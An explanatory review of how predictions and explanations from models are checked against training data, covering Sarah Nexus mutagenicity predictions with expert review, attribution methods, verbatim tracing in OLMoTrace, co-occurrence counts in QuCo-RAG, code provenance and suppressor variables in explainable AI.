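Hanser and colleagues checked the confidence by cross-validation. They divided the 8,201 chemicals into five parts and predicted each part with a model built from the other four. They then sorted the predictions into five bands of confidence. Accuracy was close to 50% in the lowest band, about what guessing would achieve, and rose with confidence to nearly 100% in the highest band.

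It did not rise in a straight line, so they fitted a curve to convert the raw value into a "standard confidence". They fitted the curve to these same results, so the straighter line it produced adds no evidence beyond the steady rise in the raw values.

The converted value is still not the chance that the prediction is right. Lhasa Limited's *Confidence and Accuracy in Sarah Nexus* (2023) describes confidence as likelihood (how well the evidence agrees) multiplied by reliability (how much relevant, good-quality data there is). On that scale, predictions with a confidence of 40% were about 70% accurate. The percentages in the examples below use this older scale, which Lhasa Limited replaced with probabilities in version 5.0.0.

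Accuracy also depends on where the chemicals come from. Hanser and colleagues tested the network and four other methods on 800 confidential intermediates from drug companies and on 1,399 chemicals from the food-safety centre of the US Food and Drug Administration. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the fraction of mutagens and the fraction of non-mutagens that a method gets right:

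| Method | Public data (cross-validation) | Drug intermediates | Food-safety data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis network | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Random forest | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| Support vector machine | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| Decision tree | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.74 |

Predicting through readable fragments reduced accuracy only slightly. But every method did worst on the drug intermediates, the chemicals that matter most for ICH M7. There the network found only 53% of the mutagens, compared with 78% in the public data, and 55% of its positive predictions were right, compared with 79%. Its positive predictions were less often right partly because only 30% of the intermediates were mutagenic. The check of confidence against accuracy used the public data, so a given confidence may well indicate lower accuracy for an intermediate.

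### Compound 11: confident, with no relevant evidence

Before a 2019 workshop, participants received 20 compounds likely to give ambiguous predictions. *The importance of expert review to clarify ambiguous situations for (Q)SAR predictions* (Foster, Fowkes and colleagues, 2020) describes how Lhasa Limited staff reviewed these compounds with Derek Nexus and Sarah Nexus.

Sarah Nexus predicted that compound 11 was not mutagenic, with a confidence of 58%, which Foster and colleagues translate into an expected accuracy of about 75%. Derek Nexus gave the result "equivocal" because the compound has an N-methylol group (a nitrogen atom attached to a CH₂OH group). Such compounds can release formaldehyde, which reacts with DNA. The reviewers treat the equivocal result as a warning.

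The fragments behind Sarah's prediction were a carboxyl and an alkoxyl group, both common in harmless chemicals. None of the training examples contained an N-methylol group, the one part of the molecule that worried the chemists, so the evidence gave no information about it. The chemists dismissed the prediction and put the compound in class 3, and it tested positive.

Sarah Nexus places a compound outside its domain if any atom is not part of a fragment that the training data adequately represent, which in the 2014 version meant a fragment found in at least four chemicals. The program still made a prediction for this compound. The rule checks atoms one by one, and smaller fragments from other molecules presumably covered the nitrogen, carbon and oxygen of the N-methylol group, even though no training example had them in this arrangement.

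The prediction for another compound in the set, compound 1, had lower confidence but better evidence. Derek Nexus gave a warning because the compound can be converted in bacterial tests into an aromatic amine, a type of chemical that is often mutagenic. Sarah Nexus predicted "not mutagenic" with a confidence of only 40%, but its training examples contained the group in question. They included two close relatives of the suspected amine, both of which had tested negative in several strains of bacteria. The reviewers accepted the prediction, and the compound tested negative.

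### Compound 4: mutagenic neighbours for the wrong reason

Sarah Nexus predicted that compound 4 was mutagenic, with only 7% confidence. The only fragment used in the prediction was a carboxylic acid group, which normally has a negative signal. The neighbours, a mixture of mutagenic and non-mutagenic chemicals, outweighed that signal and made the prediction positive.

The reviewers found that the mutagenic neighbours contained aromatic amine or nitro groups, which are well-known causes of mutations and are absent from compound 4. The most similar neighbour, furegrelate sodium, shares compound 4's main ring structure, including the acid group, and had tested negative in five strains. Without the neighbours whose activity came from the amine or nitro groups, the remaining examples supported a negative prediction. The reviewers chose class 5, and compound 4 tested negative.

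A count alone cannot make this correction, because a mutagenic neighbour is counted as evidence that the new molecule is mutagenic even if a nitro group at the other end of the neighbour is the cause. Lhasa Limited lists this problem in a checklist for reviewers and notes that it is more common with statistical models.

Leaving out examples is risky because a reviewer who may discard any inconvenient neighbour can reach any verdict. Here, the discarded chemicals had groups that would set off alerts in Derek Nexus, which was a reason to exclude them regardless of the verdict. A reviewer should apply the same test to the harmless neighbours, since one of them may be harmless only because it has a group that suppresses mutations.

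### Compound 19: a fragment with no match

Compound 19 contains a nitrogen atom bonded to a fluorine atom and two sulfonyl groups. This arrangement did not occur in Sarah's training data, so the program placed the compound outside its domain. Derek Nexus found no alert but warned that the arrangement was absent from its reference collection.

With no examples to examine, the reviewers reasoned from the compound's chemistry. It is a reagent for attaching fluorine to other molecules, so it is reactive by design, and they thought the unfamiliar feature might well react with DNA. They chose class 3, and the compound tested positive.

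Regulators tend to expect such compounds to be harmless. *COM guidance statement (G11)* (2026), from the UK government's advisory Committee on Mutagenicity, repeats the reasoning in ICH M7 that scientists understand well which structures react with DNA, so a mutagenic structure is unlikely to fall outside a model's domain. ICH M7 still requires further assessment before such a compound can go into class 5, and compound 19 supports that requirement.

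New data can fill these gaps and sometimes change predictions. Hasselgren and colleagues ran 3,367 compounds through successive versions of six models that spanned four to eight years. In every model, fewer than 5% of the predictions changed from negative to positive. Guidance on ICH M7 recommends rerunning the predictions before a drug goes on the market, but not after every update.

### Before and after review

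Foster and colleagues give the results for 17 of the 20 compounds. "Combined" means that a compound counts as positive if either program calls it positive:

| | Mutagens called positive | Non-mutagens called positive | Non-mutagens called negative | Mutagens called negative | Equivocal | Outside domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Derek Nexus | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Sarah Nexus | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
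| Combined | 3 | 6 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| After expert review | 5 | 3 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The combined predictions were right for five compounds and the reviewers for eleven. Review cut false alarms from six to three but still left two mutagens with a negative verdict, which is a more dangerous mistake than a false alarm.

The improvement is encouraging, but it rests on only 17 compounds, and the 95% Wilson interval for 11 correct out of 17 runs from about 41% to 83%. The compounds were also chosen to be hard, so the programs' scores are much worse than usual. On more ordinary datasets, the two programs agree on 70–85% of compounds, and when they agree they are right up to 90% of the time. Toxicologists elsewhere might not do as well as these reviewers, who work for the company that makes the software, know its weaknesses better than most users do, and also consulted published test results for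 similar compounds.

The missing three compounds are all carboxylic acid halides, which are hard to label because their Ames results can depend on the solvent used. One common solvent, DMSO, reacts with them to form a different chemical that causes mutations. The training data contain two such halides that tested positive in DMSO and negative in another solvent, and Lhasa Limited labelled both negative. That is sensible, but labelling them positive would have changed the counts even though the chemicals were the same.

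According to Cayley, when sources give conflicting results for a chemical, Sarah's developers use the result from a trusted database if there is one, and otherwise remove the chemical. This probably makes the remaining labels more accurate, but it also hides some of the disagreement between tests, so a label share of 95% may look more certain than it is.

### When the fragments are the model

With a hypothesis network, the program calculates its answer from the fragments and neighbours it displays, so there is no separate explanation that could misrepresent which features the model used. The user needs to see both the fragments and the neighbours. For compound 4, the fragment alone would have suggested the opposite answer, and only the neighbours showed where the prediction came from.

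The assessment of all three compounds depends on what the training data show about those features, which is still open to question. Sarah Nexus did use the carboxyl group in compound 11, but that group had nothing to do with whether the compound was dangerous.

A neural network brings back the question of what the model used. Walter, Webb and Gillet (2024), in *Interpreting Neural Network Models for Toxicity Prediction by Extracting Learned Chemical Features*, trained networks on a collection of 7,662 chemicals with Ames results. Each network received a molecule as a list of 2,048 entries, which record the small groups of atoms that it contains. To find out which atoms mattered, they used a feature attribution method called integrated gradients. The score of entry i is

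a_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + β(x − x′))/∂x_i dβ

F is the network's output, x is the molecule's list, and x′ is a list of zeros. As β goes from 0 to 1, the molecule's entries rise from zero to their real values, and the integral averages how strongly the output responds to entry i along the way. Walter and colleagues then divided each entry's score among the atoms it describes.

They also developed a method based on the network's inner neurons. For each neuron, it finds the training chemicals that activate that neuron most strongly, extracts the fragments they share, and highlights those fragments in the new molecule. One network yielded 39,164 fragments, which together contained 101 of the 102 Derek alerts in the training data. Fragments with an aromatic nitro group came from 213 of the 512 neurons, and a single neuron could respond to several unrelated groups, so neurons did not correspond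 one-to-one with alerts.

Walter and colleagues then compared the highlighted atoms with the atoms in Derek's alerts. Their measure, the AUC, is 1 if every alert atom has a higher score than every other atom, and about 0.5 if the scores are random. They trained one network on labels from Derek Nexus and another on the real Ames results:

| Labels in training | Median AUC, integrated gradients | Median AUC, fragments from neurons |
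|---|---|---|
| Derek alerts | 0.964 | 0.935 |
| Ames results | 0.905 | 0.883 |

These values are high, so the atoms highlighted by the networks mostly matched the experts' alerts. The first row is the cleaner test because Derek's rules produced the labels, so the alert atoms are the true reason for each label. For real Ames results, the alerts are only the experts' best account of the cause. Walter and colleagues calculated the AUC only for correct predictions of toxicity, so both rows leave out the chemicals that the network got wrong. A user deciding whether to trust a new prediction can't tell whether these values apply to it, because they don't know whether it is correct.

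A low AUC is hard to interpret. The network may have relied on the wrong atoms, the attribution method may have misreported what the network did, or both may have worked correctly. For one nitro compound, the fragment method highlighted the nitro group and the whole benzene ring, which most chemists would accept, but it scored only 0.83 because the alert includes just one atom of the ring.

In another case, with an AUC of 0.167, Walter and colleagues traced the fault. The molecule had a nitroso group, a known cause of mutations, and the neuron that contributed most to the prediction seems to have responded to it. But the fragment they show for that neuron also contained a nitro group, which the molecule lacked, so the fragment did not match and the method left the neuron out of the explanation. Anyone who looked up the highlighted atoms in the training data would have counted how often the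 wrong part of the molecule appeared.

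## Language models: checking explanations and answers against text corpora

Sarah Nexus displays the fragments and neighbours that produce its answer. A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, has no such display, but it will write an explanation if asked. The explanation may not reflect what the model used to reach its answer. A user can still check whether the words it cites tend to appear with the predicted label in labelled data.

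### The words an explanation cites

Patil (2025), in *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations*, gave the language model DeepSeek-R1 texts from three collections and asked for a label and an explanation each time:

- IMDB: 25,000 film reviews, positive or negative (the model got 96.5% right);
- AG News: 7,458 news articles on four subjects (84.7%);
- WikiOntology: 70,000 short descriptions of things in 15 categories, such as albums and companies (96.9%).

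To find out which words favour each label, Patil trained simple linear classifiers on the same datasets. A linear classifier has a weight β for each word and label. The contribution of the word f to the label c in the text x is

contribution = TFIDF(f, x) × β(c, f)

where TFIDF(f, x) is larger if f occurs often in x and seldom in other texts. A word with a positive contribution supports the label, and a word with a negative one contradicts it. In a review that calls the cast superb and the plot dull, "superb" would support "positive" and "dull" would contradict it. The weights do much the same job as label shares, except that the classifier learns them for all the words together.

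For each text, Patil took the five strongest supporting words and the five strongest contradicting words, and measured what fraction of each group appeared in DeepSeek-R1's explanation. With logistic regression as the linear classifier, the averages were:

| Dataset | Supporting words cited, correct predictions | Supporting words cited, wrong predictions | Contradicting words cited, correct predictions | Contradicting words cited, wrong predictions |
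|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiOntology | 51.5% | 30.2% | 12.0% | 21.1% |
| AG News | 53.4% | 47.2% | 15.4% | 24.7% |
| IMDB | 27.7% | 21.2% | 13.0% | 19.8% |

On all three datasets, explanations of correct predictions cited more supporting words and fewer contradicting ones than explanations of incorrect predictions. Replacing logistic regression with a support vector machine gave the same pattern with somewhat larger differences. Using three or seven words instead of five didn't change the direction of the differences. The figures for IMDB are probably low because people can express an opinion in many ways and a synonym doesn't count as a match.

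The pattern is less surprising than it looks, because "supporting" and "contradicting" refer to the linear classifier's label, which may differ from DeepSeek-R1's. For example, the linear classifier might correctly label an article about a football club's finances "Sports", while DeepSeek-R1 labels it "Business" and cites "profit" and "shares". Those words support DeepSeek-R1's answer, but they count as contradicting because they are evidence against "Sports". Some of the difference between right and wrong predictions must therefore come from the two models disagreeing. Disagreement is a useful warning sign, but comparing the two labels is enough to detect it, without reading the explanation. A stricter test would use only texts that both models label the same way.

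Patil also deleted words from the AG News articles to see whether DeepSeek-R1's predictions depended on them. Its accuracy was 85.4% after deleting random words, 84.8% after deleting supporting words and 87.7% after deleting contradicting ones, so the words influence the model, but not by much. The higher accuracy after deleting contradicting words makes sense if the linear classifier is usually right, since those words point away from the classifier's answer.

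### Phrases and pairs of names

Most answers from language models have no label. The answer to "Who directed *Beowulf & Grendel*?" is a name, and the training data are mostly running text from web pages and other documents. Two natural alternatives are to count how often a phrase from the answer occurs in the training text, or how often two names that the answer connects occur in the same passage.

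The pair of film title and director's name is closer to the earlier lookups. If the title serves as the pattern and the director's name as the label, the support, n, is the number of passages that contain the title, and k is the number that contain both.

### OLMoTrace: finding the longest verbatim match

Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe a system for looking up phrases. It works with OLMo, a family of language models whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes all the training data. For the largest of them, this is 3.2 billion documents with 4.6 trillion tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Given an answer from the model, OLMoTrace goes through five steps:

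1. It finds every stretch of the answer that occurs word for word in the training data and that can't be made longer without losing the match. A stretch may not run past the end of a sentence or begin or end inside a word.
2. It keeps the most distinctive stretches, up to one for every 20 tokens of the answer. To measure distinctiveness, it multiplies together the overall frequencies of the tokens and prefers low results, which favours long stretches with unusual words.
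3. It fetches up to ten training documents for each stretch, choosing at random if there are more.
4. It merges stretches that overlap, and extracts that come from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents by how well their words match the user's question and the answer, using a standard search-engine formula called BM25.

The first step is the hardest. An answer of 458 tokens, the average in one test, contains about 105,000 possible stretches, and checking each against the whole training set would take far too long. OLMoTrace uses a suffix array, which is an index of every position in the training text, sorted in dictionary order by the text that begins there. Part of such an index might look like this:

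- built for profit
- built for the 1962 World Fair
- built in a day

Suppose an answer contains "built for the 1962 Olympics". In a list sorted in dictionary order, this phrase would fall between "built for profit" and "built for the 1962 World Fair". The entry that shares the longest beginning with it must be one of these two neighbours, and here the longest match is "built for the 1962". One search is therefore enough for each starting point in the answer. Each step of the search halves the remaining list, so it takes only about 40 steps. OLMoTrace searches from all the answer's tokens at once, then drops any match that lies inside a longer one. In the test, searching and fetching documents took an average of 4.5 seconds per answer.

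Liu and colleagues suggest using OLMoTrace to check facts. In their example, OLMo wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair, and OLMoTrace found the same words in ten training documents. A user can open the documents, often find the address of the original web page, and judge whether the source is trustworthy.

But they warn against treating the documents as the cause of the answer, or as evidence or citations for it. For example, the made-up sentence about the Olympics is false if the building is the Space Needle, yet four of its words match the training data exactly. A document may also contain the whole sentence because its writer is denying it. Some of the documents aren't about the right subject. Liu and colleagues had the language model GPT-4o rate the top five documents for each of 98 conversations, and it rated 55% of them as relevant.

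The number of matches is not a good measure of support either. OLMoTrace extends every stretch until one more word would leave no match, so most stretches occur no more than ten times. A well-documented fact and an obscure one can both have only a few matches, because the stretch for the well-documented fact will be longer.

*One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tests whether verbatim matches go with correct answers by tracing 26,382 English answers in which OLMo judged moral dilemmas and explained its reasoning. Only about 3.1% of the tokens were part of a match, and the figure was nearly the same for correct and incorrect answers. Some matches were stock phrases like "Step 1:" or repetitions of the question. "Correct" here means agreement with human moral judgements, so the result might be different for questions of fact, where the exact words matter more.

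*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 survey, says that verbatim matching works well for memorised facts, but that for translation, poetry or reasoning the matches don't explain how the model combined information from several sources.

### QuCo-RAG: counting pairs of names

Min, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *QuCo-RAG*, count pairs of names to decide when a language model needs retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search program finds relevant documents and adds them to the model's input. Searching for every sentence is slow and can bring in irrelevant text, so many systems search only when the model's confidence seems low, for example when it gives its next word a low probability. But models are often confident in false statements. In one example, a model showed little uncertainty when it named the wrong director for a film, but was apparently uncertain about "II", which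 it only had to copy from the question.

QuCo-RAG uses the training data instead of the model's confidence. Before the model starts to answer, the system looks up the names in the question and searches Wikipedia if they occur fewer than 1,000 times on average. After each sentence that the model writes, it does the following:

1. A small language model extracts the facts as triplets of a name, a relation and another name, such as ("Beowulf & Grendel", "directed by", "Sturla Gunnarsson").
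2. For each triplet, the system counts the passages of up to 1,000 tokens in the training data that contain both names.
3. If the count for any triplet is below 1, it searches Wikipedia for the first name and the relation.
4. The model writes the sentence again with the three best search results in front of it.

The count leaves out the relation because people can phrase it in many ways, such as "employed by" or "worked at", while names vary less.

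One test question was to name the mother of the director of the film *Polish-Russian War*. The title is rare, so the system searched at once, and the model correctly named the director as Xawery Żuławski. It then wrote that his mother was Anna Żuławski. The two names never occur together in the training data, so the system searched for "Xawery Żuławski mother" and the model corrected the answer to Małgorzata Braunek.

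Min and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 questions from each of two collections, 2WikiMultihopQA and HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts like this. They used three sizes of OLMo-2 and compared QuCo-RAG with six other ways of using search. The table gives the percentage of answers that matched the correct one exactly:

| Model | 2Wiki: no search | 2Wiki: best other method | 2Wiki: QuCo-RAG | HotpotQA: no search | HotpotQA: best other method | HotpotQA: QuCo-RAG |
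|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 20.1 | 25.3 | 32.7 | 22.6 | 29.7 | 35.3 |
| 13 billion | 28.5 | 29.7 | 41.7 | 24.4 | 29.7 | 35.0 |
| 32 billion | 33.3 | 37.4 | 46.8 | 22.0 | 30.8 | 41.6 |

These are large improvements, and searching more often doesn't explain them. With the smallest model on 2WikiMultihopQA, QuCo-RAG searched 2.6 times per question, while a method that searches after every sentence searched five times and got only 21.1% right. Better search terms may explain part of the difference. QuCo-RAG leaves the doubtful name out of its search, whereas two other methods searched for the wrong director in the *Polish-Russian War* example and got irrelevant documents.

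Removing either check lowered the smallest model's score on 2WikiMultihopQA, from 32.7% to 30.2% without the check before the answer and to 27.6% without the check after each sentence.

Min and colleagues also sorted the 2WikiMultihopQA questions by how often, on average, the names in each question occur in the training data. Without search, the smallest model answered 52 of 416 questions correctly (12.5%) when the average was 50 or less, and 147 of 584 (25%) when it was higher. Above 50, accuracy did not rise steadily with the average. A low count is therefore a reason to expect an error, but the model was wrong about three times in four even for the most common names.

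### Why absence can mean more than presence

Min and colleagues argue that finding no co-occurrences is more informative than finding some. If two names never occur together in trillions of tokens, a sentence that connects them is probably false. But the sentence may also be false when the names do occur together, because the passages may connect them in some other way or not at all. For example, many passages will mention both a film's director and its leading actor, so the count would "support" a sentence that swapped their roles.

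They measured the second half of this argument. They took 200 wrong answers from each collection and had a language model mark the false sentences:

| | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA |
|---|---|---|
| False sentences | 183 | 202 |
| Caught because a pair had a count of zero | 95 (52%) | 95 (47%) |
| Missed | 88 | 107 |
| Missed because the names do occur together, but in a different relation | 60 | 63 |

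About half of the false sentences passed the check. Since the sample contains only questions that the system got wrong, the check may catch a larger share of false sentences in general.

How strong the evidence from a zero is also depends on how often true sentences have a count of zero. The strength of the evidence is the ratio

P(count = 0 | false) / P(count = 0 | true)

The table above gives a numerator of about 0.5 but no denominator, because the sample was of wrong answers. Suppose a model writes 1,000 sentences, 200 of them false, and half of the false ones have a count of zero. The outcome for two possible rates among true sentences would be:

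| True sentences with a count of zero | False, if the count is zero | False, if the count is above zero |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100 of 140 (71%) | 100 of 860 (12%) |
| 25% | 100 of 300 (33%) | 100 of 700 (14%) |

Finding the names together only lowers the risk of an error from 20% to 12% or 14%, depending on the case. Not finding them together is a serious warning in the first case but a mild one in the second.

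A true sentence can have a count of zero for several reasons. The answer may use "NYC" where the training data have "New York City", or it may describe something that happened after the data were collected. The names may also be so rare that they are unlikely to appear together. If a village schoolteacher appears in only three passages, the absence of her brother from all three means little. If two famous people each appear in thousands of passages, a zero is much more suspicious. QuCo-RAG treats both zeros alike because it uses only k, not how often each name appears on its own.

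Min and colleagues accept these false alarms because an undetected error may do much more harm than an unnecessary search. That is reasonable for a system that responds to an alarm by searching, but a user who responded by rejecting the answer would lose more true statements.

A stricter version of QuCo-RAG also looks for the two names and the relation as one exact phrase. This raised the share of false sentences caught to 81% on HotpotQA and 77% on 2WikiMultihopQA, and the share of correct answers rose by just over two percentage points. But the number of searches rose by 39% and 51%, respectively, presumably in part because many true facts never appear in exactly those words.

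### Adding phrase counts to the model's own confidence

Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, found that even simple questions often contain phrases that are missing from the training data. They used RedPajama, a public collection of 1.3 trillion tokens, and models trained on it. In NQ-Open, a set of general-knowledge questions, 21% of all four-token sequences and 44% of all five-token sequences never occur in RedPajama. One missing sequence was "asked king to send him". A count of zero is therefore routine for a short run of ordinary words, though it is suspicious for a pair of well-known names.

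They mainly asked whether such counts help to detect false answers. They had the models answer questions from NQ-Open, TriviaQA (a quiz collection) and CoQA, where the answer is usually a few words from a given passage. They measured the model's confidence in each answer by the average log-probability it assigned to the answer's tokens. They also counted how often word sequences from the question and answer, and key phrases such as "Communist Manifesto", appeared in RedPajama.

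On their own, the counts were poor predictors. For the two sets without a passage, counts from the question gave an AUC of about 0.6 (0.5 is chance). The relation wasn't always in the expected direction, since very common answers were often false. In CoQA, counts from the question didn't help, but answers that occurred often in the corpus were clearly more likely to be correct.

Zhang and colleagues then trained small decision trees to tell true answers from false ones, with equal numbers of each. The accuracy for the larger model, which has 7 billion parameters, was:

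| Questions | Model's confidence only | Confidence and counts |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 77.3% | 78.1% |
| NQ-Open | 58.8% | 72.7% |
| CoQA | 71.2% | 72.8% |

The counts added less than two points on TriviaQA and CoQA. They added 14 points on NQ-Open, but the tree with confidence alone did unusually badly there. A simple cutoff on the confidence reached 64.2%, and the gain over that cutoff was 8.5 points. Results on NQ-Open also varied a lot between the five runs, with standard deviations of 6 to 13 points.

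Some of the false answers that the counts detected didn't reflect false knowledge. One tree for NQ-Open separated out a group of 57 false answers, and the examples from this group contained only "Q:", which any reader would notice without a corpus.

### Reworded text and renamed code

All these methods use exact matching, so they can miss a source that the model has reworded. One can measure this effect precisely in computer code, because renaming a program's variables does not change how it works.

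Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets*, took fragments from a collection of 100,000 pieces of code, replaced some of the names with random strings, and tried to find the piece that each fragment came from. Any word of more than three letters that occurred at least three times in the fragment had a 20% chance of replacement. The score for a fragment is 1 if its source comes first in the search results, ½ if it comes second, ⅓ if it comes third, and so on. They compared OLMoTrace with their own method, HybridSourceTracker:

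| Length of fragment | OLMoTrace | HybridSourceTracker |
|---|---|---|
| 7 tokens | 26.1% | 10.5% |
| 15 tokens | 31.4% | 35.0% |
| 60 tokens | 44.3% | 89.6% |
| 480 tokens | 67.3% | 99.3% |

(The comparison seems to favour HybridSourceTracker a little, because only half of its fragments went through the renaming procedure.)

Each changed name in a code fragment interrupts OLMoTrace's match, leaving short pieces like "for i in range" that occur in many programs. This happens even with a fragment of 60 tokens, about six lines of code, which should be long enough to identify the source. OLMoTrace does better than its rival on very short fragments, which rarely contain a changed name.

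HybridSourceTracker first uses a neural network to find the 100 pieces of code most similar to the fragment. It then ranks them with Winnowing, an older method for detecting plagiarism. Winnowing turns sequences of five characters into numbers, keeps some of these numbers as the program's fingerprints, and compares two programs by how many fingerprints they share. Changing a name in the code removes only a few fingerprints.

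The fragments in this test came directly from the collection, so each had a known source. Code from a language model may combine many sources or have no particular source, so Gurioli and colleagues tested only copied and renamed code. They also point out that finding similar code doesn't prove that the model memorised it.

### Models with secret training data

The developers of most widely used language models don't publish their training data, so outsiders can't search it. A developer could run a system like OLMoTrace on its own data and show users the results. According to Gurioli and colleagues, the European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, but a summary doesn't let outsiders search the data itself.

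Min and colleagues applied QuCo-RAG to models whose training data are secret, checking them against the OLMo-2 data instead. They assumed that all large collections draw on much the same web pages, books and encyclopaedias. On 2WikiMultihopQA, the share of correct answers rose from 26.4% without search to 50.0% for Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 32 billion parameters, and from 50.1% to 59.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5-chat. The best other methods reached 35.9% and 51.0%, respectively.

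Counts borrowed from the OLMo-2 data evidently work well for deciding when to search, but they don't describe what other models learned from. If two names never occur together in the OLMo-2 data, probably little public text connects them, so a sentence that does is worth checking whichever model wrote it. But GPT-5-chat may have learned the connection from a document that isn't in the OLMo-2 data.

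## When training-data association and model use come apart

Counts from another corpus can't show what a model learned, but counts from its own training data don't settle the matter either. They show whether a feature is associated with a label, meaning that the label's frequency changes with the feature. A model uses a feature if changing that feature alone can change the prediction. A feature can have either property without the other:

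| | Associated with the label | Not associated with the label |
|---|---|---|
| The model uses it | "Posting" in the newsgroup messages | A patient's breakfast before a blood test |
| The model doesn't use it | The clock in the "Dog" sound clips | A hospital tag on an X-ray, for a network that ignores such tags |

The newsgroup classifier relied on "Posting", while the sound classifier did just as well without the clock. In a 2022 experiment described below, adding a tag rarely changed the X-ray network's answer. The breakfast example needs more explanation, because it isn't obvious why a model would use a feature unrelated to the label.

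### Suppressor variables

Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, describe a doctor who measures a patient's blood glucose to check for diabetes, although the patient has ignored the instruction to skip breakfast. In their simplified model, the reading is

G = 85 + 0.4·C + 40·Y + U

C is the amount of carbohydrate in the breakfast, Y is 1 if the patient has diabetes and 0 otherwise, and U is random noise with a standard deviation of 10. Breakfast and diabetes are independent here, so 15% of patients have diabetes whether they ate a lot or a little. Counting how often "large breakfast" appears with diabetes in the training data would therefore give only this base rate.

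A good classifier still needs information about the breakfast. Suppose the reading is 135. If C was 125, the expected reading without diabetes is 85 + 50 = 135, so there is no sign of diabetes. If C was 25, the expected reading is 95 without diabetes and 135 with it, so diabetes is very likely.

Breakfast is a suppressor variable, a feature with no association with the label that still helps a model by cancelling noise in another feature. The arithmetic is simplest when the cancellation is perfect. Let the label y be +1 or −1, let x₁ be the label plus noise, and let x₂ be the same noise. If the noise is −2, 0 or 2, there are six equally likely cases:

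| Label y | Noise | x₁ | x₂ | x₁ − x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −2 | −1 | −2 | +1 |
| +1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| +1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | +1 |
| −1 | −2 | −3 | −2 | −1 |
| −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| −1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | −1 |

Every value of x₂ occurs once with each label, so its label share is always 50%. A model that uses only x₁ can be right at most 67% of the time, because the values −1 and 1 occur with both labels. But x₁ − x₂ equals the label in every row. A check for class-specificity rejects x₂, even though a faithful explanation of a model that computes x₁ − x₂ has to include x₂.

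Usually x₂ matches the noise only in part. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, give the best linear model for that case. If x₁ has a weight of 1, the weight of x₂ is

w₂ = −c·s₁/s₂

where c is the correlation between the noise in the two features, and s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of that noise. With c = 0.8 and three times as much noise in x₁ as in x₂, the suppressor's weight is −2.4. Keeping only the highest-ranked features therefore doesn't get rid of suppressors, and here it would keep x₂ and drop x₁.

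### Must an important feature be associated with the label?

*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) proposes that a feature should count as important only if it is statistically associated with the label. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) calls this requirement the statistical association property. A method has the property if every feature it marks as important is statistically dependent on the label. The 2026 paper considers the property necessary but not sufficient. "Posting" shows why it is not sufficient, since it would easily pass.

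An explanation can correctly identify a feature the model uses and still mislead the people who read it. Suppose a blood marker for a disease has a different normal level in men and women, although the disease is equally common in both. A good model will adjust for sex, but a doctor who sees "sex" highlighted may wrongly conclude that one sex is at greater risk. Similarly, a regulator who finds that a hiring model gives weight to a protected attribute may suspect discrimination, even if the model is using it to remove the attribute's influence from another feature. An explanation that recommends changes might suggest a larger breakfast because entering one lowers the predicted risk of diabetes for a given glucose reading, although eating one wouldn't make the patient healthier.

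Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues worked out how common explanation methods treat a suppressor. The table below applies those methods to the last row of the six-case example, where x₁ is 1, x₂ is 2 and the model's output is −1:

| Method | What it measures | Result for x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, LIME | Effect of a small change in x₂ | −1 (x₁ gets +1) |
| Integrated gradients | Effect of raising x₂ from 0 to its actual value | −2 |
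| SHAP, treating features as independent | Average effect of revealing x₂ | −2 |
| SHAP, allowing for correlations | Average effect of revealing x₂ | −0.5 |
| Counterfactual explanation | Smallest change that brings the output to the boundary, 0 | Lower x₂ by 0.5 and raise x₁ by 0.5 |
| Permutation importance | Accuracy after shuffling x₂ among the examples | Falls from 100% to 67% |
| Pixel flipping | Accuracy after deleting x₂ | Falls from 100% to 67% |
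| Partial dependence plot | Average output at each x₂ when x₁ varies independently | Falls as x₂ rises |
| M-plot, FIRM | Average output of the real examples at each x₂ | Always 0, so no importance |
| Pattern | Covariance between x₂ and the output | 0, so no importance |

Haufe and colleagues also list layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a heat-map method for neural networks, among the methods that highlight suppressors. The three methods that give x₂ no importance all account for how features vary together in real data. M-plots and FIRM closely resemble a lookup, except that they average the model's predictions instead of counting labels.

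Another remedy, from Martin and Haufe, changes how Shapley values handle the other features. Ordinary Shapley values that allow for correlations compare patients who happen to have the same glucose reading. Among those patients, a bigger breakfast goes with less diabetes, because the breakfast explains the reading. Their version, cc-Shapley, calculates what would happen if everyone's reading were set to 135. Breakfast then has no connection with diabetes and gets a score of zero. The calculation requires knowing what causes what, which generally can't be learned from data alone.

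### True to the model or true to the data

The opposing view is that an explanation should describe the model, whatever the data look like. By that standard, a score of zero for x₂ is wrong, because the model subtracts x₂ from x₁. If a patient with a reading of 135 records a breakfast value of 25 instead of the correct 125, the model will wrongly predict diabetes. Anyone judging that prediction needs to know that it depended on the breakfast entry.

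Chen and colleagues, who showed that one kind of Shapley value credits a feature the model doesn't use, think the choice of explanation should depend on its purpose. They trained a model to predict who would fail to repay a loan. They then simulated applicants changing up to ten features to average values, starting with those an explanation ranked highest. The predicted risk fell much faster when the explanation credited only features the model used, so that kind of explanation was better advice for an applicant.

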